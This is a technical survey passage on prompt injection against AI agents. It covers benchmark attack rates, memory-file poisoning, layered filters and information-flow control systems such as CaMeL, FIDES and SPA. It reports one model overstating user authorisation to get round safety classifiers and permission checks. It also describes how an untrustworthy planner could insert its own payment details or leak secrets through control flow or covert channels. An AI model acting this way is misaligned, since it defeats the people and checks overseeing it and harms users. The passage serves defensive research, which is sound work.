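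Text that a user pastes into the chat arrives with the user's authority, so the ranking offers no protection against it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists following instructions inside pasted text among the problems they may see with the model, and advises them to mark such text. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on how it tested the model before release, says the model did as well as or better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on every prompt injection test. Good scores on attacks through tools evidently don't guarantee that a model will handle outside text well when it arrives marked as the user's own.

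### Authority and authentication

Attackers have a reason to imitate operator messages because a genuine one outranks the user and every document. An operator message can give the model more freedom, for example by allowing it to install a software package. It can also restrict the model or end the task.

Security engineers distinguish authentication (checking who sent a message) from authorisation (deciding what that sender may do). The ranking of sources deals only with authorisation. It assumes that the sender of each message has already been established, which the model can't do by reading. If a sentence in a document claims to come from the operations team, it looks the same whether or not the claim is true. A correct project name or an official tone makes the claim more plausible but doesn't verify it.

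A message's authority therefore has to depend on the path it takes. Pirch and colleagues describe a gateway, a component outside the model that controls who may send it messages, for instance by checking a list of approved accounts. Once the gateway has checked the sender, the scaffolding can mark a message as the operator's. A claim of authority inside a tool result still ranks lowest, however convincing it sounds.

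This works only if operators use the proper path themselves. If engineers sometimes leave orders in a shared file, the model must either ignore real orders or obey anyone who can edit the file. Suspicion has a cost too. A model with thorough training against forged messages might dismiss a genuine order to stop because it came by an unusual route. It seems best for operators to have one authenticated channel and to send every instruction through it, even the trivial ones. (What these messages reveal to the model is a separate problem.)

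Current models are not especially careful about claims of authorisation that they cannot verify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic also caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task.

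In those cases the model stretched a real permission, and no outsider had forged anything. An untrustworthy model can be expected to fail this way, and a vague "go ahead" from an operator makes it easy. If the scaffolding limits the agent to a fixed list of servers, the agent can't contact any others, however the model interprets the message.

### How often injection succeeds

The widest recent comparison is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions, kept 1,804 that worked on a range of models, and ran them in 37 scenarios where agents write code, call tools or operate a computer through its screen.

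According to Anthropic, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 0.7 per cent over ten attempts and 1.0 per cent over fifteen. The figures for Opus 5 were 0.4, 3.6 and 4.8 per cent. The most resistant model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 per cent at fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Anthropic's models ran with the company's standard misuse classifiers on, while other companies' public services may or may not include extra safeguards.

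These are large improvements. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's tests of the late-2025 model, attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. Opus 4.5 was ahead of its competitors at the time.

The averages combine very different failure rates. At fifteen attempts, Fable 5.1 failed 4.1 per cent of the time when operating a screen, 0.3 per cent when coding and never when calling tools. Scores also go out of date as attackers learn. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 at fifteen attempts at release, less than half the figure in the later card. By then the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably explains much of the rise.

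OpenAI's models show a similar contrast between channels. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for attacks that came through tools and outside content.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For Opus 4.5, p was 4.7 per cent, which would give 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent, so repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts.

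The likely reason is that scenarios differ. If scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the average over n scenarios after k attempts is

(1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

An average success rate of 5 per cent per attempt can describe a model that is slightly weak everywhere or one that is very weak in one place. Suppose an attacker makes a hundred attempts in each of ten scenarios. If every attempt has a 5 per cent chance, the attacker will almost certainly succeed at least once in every scenario. If nine scenarios are completely safe and attempts in the tenth succeed half the time, the average is still 5 per cent, but the attacker will succeed only in the tenth. The low average is little reassurance in the second case, because an attacker who learns which scenario is weak will target it.

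The success of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in one coding environment. When the model operated a screen, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. The chance of at least one success by the 200th attempt was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards.

Those rates also depend on the attacker. Gray Swan's Shade tool learns to write better attacks by trial and error. The latest coding tests, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, used an earlier version of Shade and then a stronger one with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives Anthropic's results, showing the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The filter checks tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

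| Model | Earlier attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

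The injection success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent on the same scenarios when only the attacker changed. An injection rate depends on both the model and the attacker, so a low one may mean only that the attacker was weak. The filter cut the success rate of single attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 scenarios, down from 38.

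Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, which is fair because Shade trained on the same scenarios it then attacked. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and each failure makes them more likely to be noticed. But the earlier version of Shade, at least, had trained against older Claude models and ran unchanged on the new ones, so an attacker who practised on the current model might do better.

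Attackers can also make repeated attempts by targeting many people once each. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, one attempt succeeds on average, and the other 999 recipients may never realise that anything happened.

### When an instruction outlasts the session

A single success matters more if its effects persist. Many agents keep memory files, which carry notes from one session to the next. Pirch and colleagues describe how the scaffolding of an OpenClaw-style agent builds the system prompt for each task partly from the agent's memory. If the agent copies a sentence from a web page into its notes, that sentence can later reappear in the system prompt. Text from the lowest-ranked source would then be in the most trusted part of the context, with no marker to show where it came from.

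Wang, Tu and colleagues measured the effect in 2026 in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, using a benchmark called CIK-Bench. The initials stand for the three kinds of stored files it covers: capability (programs the agent can run), identity (who the agent and its owner are, and how the agent should behave) and knowledge (facts and habits it has learned). The researchers ran 88 attack cases on a live copy of OpenClaw, covering 12 kinds of harm, such as leaked records and unauthorised refunds. They first got altered content into a stored file, then opened a new session and made an ordinary-sounding request that would do harm if the agent relied on that content. This table shows how often the harm occurred.

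| Stored files | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Capability altered | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |
| Identity altered | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Knowledge altered | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |

In one case, a false note about the owner's habits led the agent, in a later session, to refund six payments worth about $868. An agent is supposed to act on its owner's habits, so nothing in that session looked like an attack.

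Opus 4.6 resisted altered notes better than the other models did, but altered programs were the most dangerous of the three for that model. Once an agent starts a stored program, the computer runs it directly and the model has no chance to judge what it does. Newer models may well be more sceptical about their notes, but that won't help with code they don't read.

The researchers tried several defences on Sonnet 4.5. The best of their three main ones cut the attack success rate from 89.2 to 17.5 per cent for altered knowledge and from 85.4 to 9.2 per cent for altered identity, but only from 88.5 to 63.8 per cent for altered programs.

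Wang and colleagues also tried protecting the files against changes. The success rate of malicious alterations fell from 87 to 5 per cent, but the rate for legitimate updates also fell, from 100 to less than 13 per cent. They see this as a basic trade-off between safety and an agent's ability to learn. LOMAC's blanket demotions had a similar drawback.

As with the price list, the trade-off is probably less severe where memory entries have a fixed form, such as a choice between "cups" and "grams", but much of the useful content in memory is free text.

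### Training, filters and layers

Training has clearly worked to some extent, and it is the only defence that deals with meaning, such as whether a user who says "follow the manual" wants the agent to follow the sentence it is reading. But nobody can predict where training will fail. For example, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, but it did much worse than the smaller Sonnet 5 against both versions of Shade when neither model had the filter.

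Filters inspect incoming text before the model acts on it. They can be updated without retraining the model, and in the coding tests they stopped a large share of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But manuals and recipes consist mostly of instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch every planted instruction would also block a lot of ordinary text. Attackers who adapt to a given defence have defeated most published filters.

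Developers know this, and they argue for using filters in layers. In Anthropic's strongest configuration, one layer inspects incoming data and another blocks dangerous outgoing actions, so an attack has to defeat both. If the incoming layer misses 20 per cent of attacks and the outgoing layer misses 10 per cent, and their misses are unrelated, only 2 per cent get past both. Because the outgoing layer examines what the agent is about to do, it could also stop a harmful action that originated with the model rather than a web page.

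The browser tests support this case. Without extra safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and with both layers none did. Even with zero successes in 110 scenarios, the true failure rate across similar scenarios could be as high as about 2.7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The tests also used attacks that had worked against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Attacks designed specifically to get past both layers might succeed more often, particularly if the same wording worked against both.

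One safeguard can also weaken another. Anthropic's products use a classifier to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and suspicious requests are sent to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, about 64 per cent of Fable 5.1's requests went to the older model, and every successful attack was among them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though these may have been easier, since the classifier decides which requests stay with the newer model. Even so, a safeguard against misuse by users seems to have made the product more vulnerable to planted instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

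Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted it may never be fully solved. Layered defences are still worth having because they stop most careless attacks and make the rest harder to carry out, but they rely too much on the judgement of language models and classifiers to secure a sandbox against a patient attacker. Pirch and colleagues recommend treating the model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose every action must pass through a program that checks it. Checking an action well requires information about which data influenced it, which defences that track labels are meant to provide.

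## Information-flow control for AI agents

Information-flow control enforces rules on where data may go by tracking labels on the data as programs use it. Each label records how far the data is trusted and who may see it. In an AI agent, ordinary software around the model attaches the labels and checks them before each action, so the outcome of a check does not depend on how persuasive a document is.

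These systems use Biba's integrity rules almost unchanged, and they share the drawback of his low-water-mark policy. Once an untrusted page enters the context window, the agent's integrity level drops for the rest of the session.

### Two models instead of one

One approach is to keep untrusted text out of the context window of the model that calls tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent's work between two language models. The planner (Willison's "privileged" model) takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes data between them.

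If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planner instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the planner only the name. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and displays it on the planner's instruction. The planner never receives the text of the email. If the email contains an instruction to empty the inbox, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model cannot delete anything.

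Willison allowed the quarantined model to pass the planner a choice from a fixed list, because the controller can verify that the answer is on the list. The planner refers to all other output by variable name, without seeing its contents. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and any mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner defeats the protection.

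The dual-model pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to read the notes, extract the address and send the document. But anyone who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address without changing those steps, and the agent then sends the document to a stranger.

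### CaMeL

The DeepMind paper's answer is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It keeps the two models and also tracks the data that passes between steps. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, before anything has read any outside data.
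2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When a step requires understanding some text, the program calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer it needs, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with that tool's policy. If the call breaks the policy, the system can refuse it or ask the user.

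In Bob's case, the address inherits the tag of the meeting notes. The policy for sending email accepts only trusted recipients, so the user has to approve the address before the document is sent.

Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection that doesn't rely on more AI. CaMeL's interpreter applies the same rule every time, unlike a filter that misses a few attacks in every hundred.

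### FIDES and the labelling algorithm

CaMeL's planner has to write its program without seeing any results. FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, lets the planner choose one step at a time, as ordinary agents do. Each message, variable and tool result has a label (i, R), where i is either trusted or untrusted and R is the set of people who may read the data. Labels combine as follows:

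(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (min(i₁, i₂), R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here min gives the less trusted of the two levels, and ∩ keeps only the people in both sets. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a text based on both.

An output takes the combined label of everything that influenced it. The agent loop applies this rule as follows:

1. The user's message enters the planner's context with the label "trusted, anyone may read". The context's own label combines the labels of all the messages in it.
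2. The planner reads the context and proposes a tool call, which takes the context's label.
3. If the call refers to variables, the software fills in their values, each with its own label.
4. The software checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the tool's policy. It blocks the call if the check fails.
5. The tool runs. Its result takes the combined label of the call, the arguments and any data the tool read, and so does anything the tool wrote.
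6. If the result's label is more restrictive than the context's, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the name. Otherwise it adds the result to the context.
7. The loop repeats until the planner gives a final answer.

Without the variables in step 6, this would be Biba's low-water-mark policy.

Step 4 relies mainly on two policies. The first permits an important action only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. The second permits a tool to send data only to people in the data's reader set. Tools that neither send data nor change anything important need no check.

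Sometimes the planner needs to read a variable's contents. It can do so with an "inspect" tool, but the context then takes on the variable's label, and many later calls will fail. A less disruptive option is to send the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. To handle an email that may be a meeting request, the planner has the quarantined model check whether it is one and opens only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and time into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar without opening it.

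The answer is still untrusted, but it carries at most one bit, which is too little to convey an instruction. FIDES can therefore include the type of an answer in its label, and a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text. These bits add up if the planner asks many questions, so a sensible policy would also limit the total. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

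### Paying an invoice

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and has to pay it on Tuesday. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent on Monday to summarise a supplier's latest email, which requests £240 and gives an account number, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. The payment tool's policy requires the call, the account and the amount all to be trusted. The table shows the labels at each step under the FIDES rules.

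| Step | What happens | Label or result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner asks for a summary | Trusted; anyone may read |
| 2 | The email tool returns the message, and the software stores it as *email* | Untrusted; owner and supplier may read |
| 3 | The quarantined model summarises *email*, and the software stores the answer as *summary* | Untrusted; owner and supplier |
| 4 | The software shows *summary* to the owner | Allowed, because the owner is a permitted reader |
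| 5 | The owner asks the agent to pay the invoice | Trusted; anyone |
| 6 | The quarantined model extracts *account* and *amount* from *email* | Both untrusted; owner and supplier |
| 7 | The planner calls the payment tool with *account* and *amount* | Call trusted, arguments untrusted: rejected |
| 8 | The owner checks the two values and endorses them | Both trusted; owner and supplier |
| 9 | The planner repeats the call | Call and arguments trusted: allowed |
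| 10 | The bank returns a receipt that only the owner may read | Trusted; owner |

The planner's context stays trusted because every untrusted value remains in a variable. Summarising the email doesn't make its contents more trustworthy, so *summary* has the same label as *email*. A malicious email could still make the quarantined model write a false summary, but the summary can't trigger any action on its own.

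The call in step 7 fails whether the account belongs to the supplier or to a thief, because the labels are the same in both cases. Only the owner can tell whose account it is, perhaps by looking at an earlier invoice. If the owner approves the account without checking it, the agent pays whichever account is given in the email.

Endorsing two values is much safer than endorsing the whole email, because endorsing the email would put the supplier's text into the planner's context as trusted. Endorsement also does not change the reader set, so the account number is no more public than before.

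An agent that saved the payment details overnight without their label could treat them as its own trusted notes on Tuesday. SPA stores each result with its label. The next day's planner receives only a description, such as "payment details from the supplier's email", and when the plan retrieves the value, the label comes with it.

The guarantee depends on the policy for each argument, and a weaker policy would have let step 7 through. The policies in Costa and colleagues' tests required a trusted decision but not trusted arguments, so under them the owner's request would have been enough to authorise a payment to whatever account the email contained.

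### Tests on AgentDojo

Most of these systems use the AgentDojo benchmark, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack, and contains 97 user tasks such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. For the security tests, it plants an attacker's request in the emails, files or web pages that the agent will read. The benchmark combines each user task with each attack in the same setting, and programs check whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attacker's request.

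Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, now an old model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and, from a separate test, the number of attacks that succeeded. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
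| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, with or without the variables, but the variables let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on. An ordinary agent's average completion rate fell from 84 to 42 per cent with the checks on, while FIDES's was 50 per cent. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, because o1 made better use of the variables.

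CaMeL's policy checks have a similar drawback. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 32 of 48 runs without the checks and 18 of 48 with them. No attack succeeded with the checks on, but even with them off, CaMeL resisted 239 of the 240 attacks in the runs that finished.

Garby and colleagues explain why. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, a plan to summarise recent transactions wouldn't include a money transfer. These attacks fail once the planner has fixed its plan, even without labels. The other 47 pairings are a better test of the policies because a normal plan could also serve the attacker.

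AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become too easy. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, found that four recent models resisted all 105 Slack attacks without any policy checks. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a model read the attacker's text, they replaced the model's instructions with that text. Agents without policies resisted between 425 and 621 of 735 attacks, depending on the model, while agents with policies resisted all 735. This is stronger evidence for the policies than a perfect score on the standard attacks, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

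### What the newer systems changed

RTBAS, a 2025 system, aims to avoid unnecessary restrictions by labelling outputs more precisely. It estimates which messages influenced an output and bases the label on those messages rather than on the whole context. The estimate comes from either the model's attention (how strongly the model weighs each earlier piece of text) or the judgement of another language model. An agent that has read an untrusted email but ignored it can then keep its permissions. The drawback is that the estimate, and therefore the label, may be wrong.

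*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the agent plans. Its system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and policies. The planner must explain why it needs to open a variable and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data instead of approving each action. If a harmless email contains a list of ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals, though a mistaken endorsement then affects all ten.

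Kolluri and colleagues argue that judging these defences by completion rates alone undervalues them. A typical commercial agent asks for approval before every important action, so a system with labels can save its user work even if it completes no more tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of all tasks without human help, FIDES 50.1 per cent, and the ordinary agent 24.3 per cent. These figures assume that people approve harmless actions and stop harmful ones. Fewer requests should make that assumption more realistic, since people have less reason to approve them without reading.

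SPA checks the whole plan before running any of it. The planner writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a program works out every label in advance. If any tool call would break a policy, SPA rejects the entire plan, and the planner gets no second attempt. A policy check therefore never stops the agent halfway through a job with some of its effects already in place, and the planner can't use error messages to find a version that gets past the checker. If an item in a message to the user would break the display policy, though, SPA blanks out that item and delivers the rest.

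Zhou and colleagues instead let agents keep planning as they read. Their system, Elba, has models write programs in Haskell, a language whose types can specify what a program may do as well as what it returns. A type might allow a program to read files in one folder and do nothing else. Elba checks the type before running the program and rejects any program that doesn't fit. For untrusted data, it uses an existing Haskell library that lowers a program's label as the program reads. A model that has read a web page can still call tools if their policies accept its new label.

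This flexibility helped on the Slack tasks. With policies on, Elba completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Elba took about three times as long, mainly because it called the models more often.

### The guarantee in LLMbda

To get a guarantee that covers every program an agent might write, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a very small programming language with operations for querying a model, starting a separate conversation, running model-written code and attaching labels. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language. The proof assistant Lean checked the proofs, which apply to the same interpreter that runs the agents.

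An agent's answers to two emails can differ by chance alone, so the guarantee has to be probabilistic. The theorem compares the probabilities of the possible outcomes.

Let μ(q) be the probability that the agent finishes with trusted outcome q when an untrusted email has one text, and let ν(q) be the probability when the email has another text. The strictest guarantee would be μ(q) = ν(q) for every q. LLMbda guarantees that there is some ω for which

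μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

The probabilities in μ or ν can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish and policy checks stop others. Suppose the agent pays 60 per cent of the time and waits 40 per cent of the time after one email. After the other, it pays 50 per cent of the time and waits 40 per cent, and a policy check stops it in the remaining 10 per cent. This satisfies the condition, with ω giving 60 per cent to paying and 40 per cent to waiting. If the agent instead paid half the time and waited half the time after the other email, ω would need at least 60 per cent for paying and 50 per cent for waiting. These add up to 110 per cent, so the theorem rules this case out.

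Untrusted text can therefore affect how often the agent fails to finish, but has no other influence on trusted outcomes. Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on the difference:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (d_μ + d_ν)

Here d_μ and d_ν are the probabilities of not finishing in the two cases. They are 0 and 10 per cent in the permitted example, so the difference can be at most 5 per cent. If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

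### Leaks through control flow

A program's control flow is the order in which it runs its steps, including which branch it takes at each "if". Data can influence a result through control flow even if the program never copies the data into the result. For example, a program might set *approved* to "yes" and change it to "no" if an untrusted email mentions a dispute. A simple tracker marks *approved* as untrusted when the program makes the change. If the email doesn't mention a dispute, that line never runs, so *approved* remains "yes" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email's content determined the value in both cases.

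Garby and colleagues found this gap in CaMeL, using a secret account balance in place of an untrusted email. A variable that the program left unchanged could reveal whether the balance was above a threshold, yet still count as public. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s. LLMbda closes the gap by applying a condition's label to everything that depends on it, whichever branch runs. SPA does the same when it checks both branches of a plan in advance.

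Another leak came from CaMeL retrying after a failure. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal at most one bit. CaMeL's retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so repeated attempts could reveal one bit after another. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, avoids this by refining its program on simulated data until the program works, and only then running it on the real data.

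FIDES deliberately does not prevent leaks through control flow. Its guarantee covers only direct data flows, so someone who sees which tools the agent calls may learn a little about the data behind its decisions. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then take almost no publicly visible action. This tradeoff seems reasonable for an office assistant, but it is harder to justify if the agent itself might be trying to send a message.

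### Who assigns the labels

None of these proofs helps if a label is wrong at the start, and the benchmark results are little guide to how often that would happen. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clean test of the enforcement, but it amounts to knowing in advance where every attack will appear, which nobody knows for a real mailbox.

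Some labels are easy to get because mail servers can authenticate a sender's domain, and a company can usually say which staff may edit a database. But an authenticated supplier can still forward a malicious message. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might promote a document from untrusted to trusted after it passes a prompt injection filter, but the guarantee would then be no stronger than the filter.

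Someone also has to write a policy for each tool. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, worries about asking ordinary users to do this. Developers can supply defaults for common tools such as email and payments, but these will be less useful where the right policy depends on the organisation, as with rules about who may see a draft contract.

### Refusing too much

Enforcement substantially reduces task completion in every system with reported figures. The table gives completion rates on AgentDojo without attacks. The systems were tested with different models, tasks and policies, so the drop within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

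| System | Tasks | Model | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | All four settings | GPT-4o | 61% | 50% |
| CaMeL | Banking | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% |
| CaMeL | Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 29% |
| Elba | Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 43% |
| SPA | All four settings | GPT-5.4 nano | 53% | 29% |

SPA rejected about 53 per cent of its plans, mostly because they passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted data. The policy forbids this, but many ordinary tasks depend on it. Only 0.4 per cent of attacks on SPA succeeded without the checks, so on this benchmark the checks prevented four successful attacks in 949 attempts while reducing task completion by 24 percentage points. The trade-off looks better against an attacker who adapts, as in Zhou and colleagues' worst-case test.

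More precise policies should recover some of the loss. For example, a payment needs a trusted account number but can usually take its reference text from an invoice. SPA applies one requirement to all of a tool's arguments, and Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument as future work. Better models also help, as o1 did with FIDES. Neither approach will help when the user wants outside text to determine an important action.

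### Tasks that depend on outside instructions

Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks are of this kind. In one, the user asks the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it. The file is untrusted and the payment requires trusted data, so a strict policy has to block the payment.

Randori handles these tasks by letting the planner include endorsements in the program it writes before it sees any outside data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill with a different payment request.

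No label could have separated the real bill from the false one, because both came from the same file and had the same form, and the user had asked the agent to follow whatever instructions the file contained. CaMeL's evaluation includes a successful attack of the same kind, which its developers consider outside their threat model. When the user delegates a decision to a document, whoever controls the document makes the decision. A system can limit the damage by capping payments or accepting only known payees, or it can ask the user to check the payment.

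### If the planner is untrustworthy

All of these defences are designed for an outside attacker. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trusted, and that only some of the data is untrusted. Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures that arise independently of information flow. Assuming an outside attacker leaves out the main problem with a contained model, which is that the model itself may be pursuing the wrong goals.

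If the planner is untrustworthy, the integrity rules fail first. In SPA, any value that the planner writes into a plan inherits the label of the user's request, because the planner has seen only trusted information. An untrustworthy planner can therefore write an account number of its own choice into the payment call without needing a malicious invoice, and the call will pass the check in step 9 of the example without anyone's endorsement. The label shows that no outsider influenced the planner, but not that the planner is honest.

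The obvious repair, labeling everything the planner writes as untrusted, would make every important action fail its check and need human approval. This would bring back the 48 approvals that Kolluri and colleagues' ordinary agent needed and remove most of the benefit of tracking integrity.

The confidentiality rules depend less on the planner being trustworthy. If a file's reader set contains only the owner and the accountant, the software can refuse to send the file to anyone else, whatever the planner intends. This requires a stricter policy than Prudentia's, which lets a tool send data if either the recipients are permitted readers or the decision to send is trusted. An untrustworthy planner could use the second option to send anything anywhere, so operators would have to remove it. They would also need to track control flow, because a planner that has read a secret could otherwise reveal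 it through its choice of actions.

Variables were meant to protect the planner from the data, but they are also useful under this threat model because they stop the planner from reading it. In CaMeL and SPA, the planner never sees tool results, although CaMeL's retries do return some error messages. FIDES gives much less protection because its planner may open any variable. Opening one restricts what the planner can do afterwards, but the planner retains the information. Operators could fix this by treating the planner as a reader and leaving it out of the reader set for sensitive documents.

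The quarantined model still reads the hidden data, and in the FIDES tests it was the same model as the planner. If the planner is untrustworthy, its quarantined copy probably is too. The copy can pass on much less information through a yes-or-no answer than through a free-text summary.

Limits that don't depend on the planner's motives hold up best when the planner is malicious. Zhou and colleagues' proof treats the planner, a language model, as an arbitrary source of programs, so any property that the type system guarantees also holds for programs from a malicious model. One of their agents could add a citation to a bibliography only by fetching it from a publications database. None of its 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent. A dishonest model in that system couldn't invent a paper, but it could still choose misleading ones.

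Garby and colleagues make a similar claim for LLMbda, that if a plan contains no endorsements, even a fully compromised planner has no authority beyond what the tools allow. In their tests, removing endorsement moderately reduced the number of banking runs Randori completed, from 36 to 30 of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Even without endorsements, a payment tool that accepts any trusted account number would accept one that the planner made up. The tool therefore needs its own limits, such as a list of approved payees that the planner can't edit, much like Clark and Wilson's certified procedures.

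## Covert channels, timing signals and limits on capacity

FIDES and similar systems attach labels to messages, variables and tool results. A model can also learn something from how long a search took, or from whether another program on the same machine had just filled the disk, but the label on the search result reflects neither. Paths like these, which carry information although nobody built them to, are called covert channels. Most research on covert channels is about stopping secrets from leaving shared computers, but the results largely apply to incoming information too.

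### Lampson's customer and service

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a program, called the service, that receives a customer's private data. A program that calculates income tax, for example, could harm the customer by getting the tax wrong or by passing the customer's income to the program's owner. A wrong answer leaves evidence that the customer can use to demand a refund, but a leak usually leaves none, so Lampson concentrated on leaks. It is similarly hard to detect that a contained model has learned something it shouldn't know, because nothing looks different until the model acts on that knowledge.

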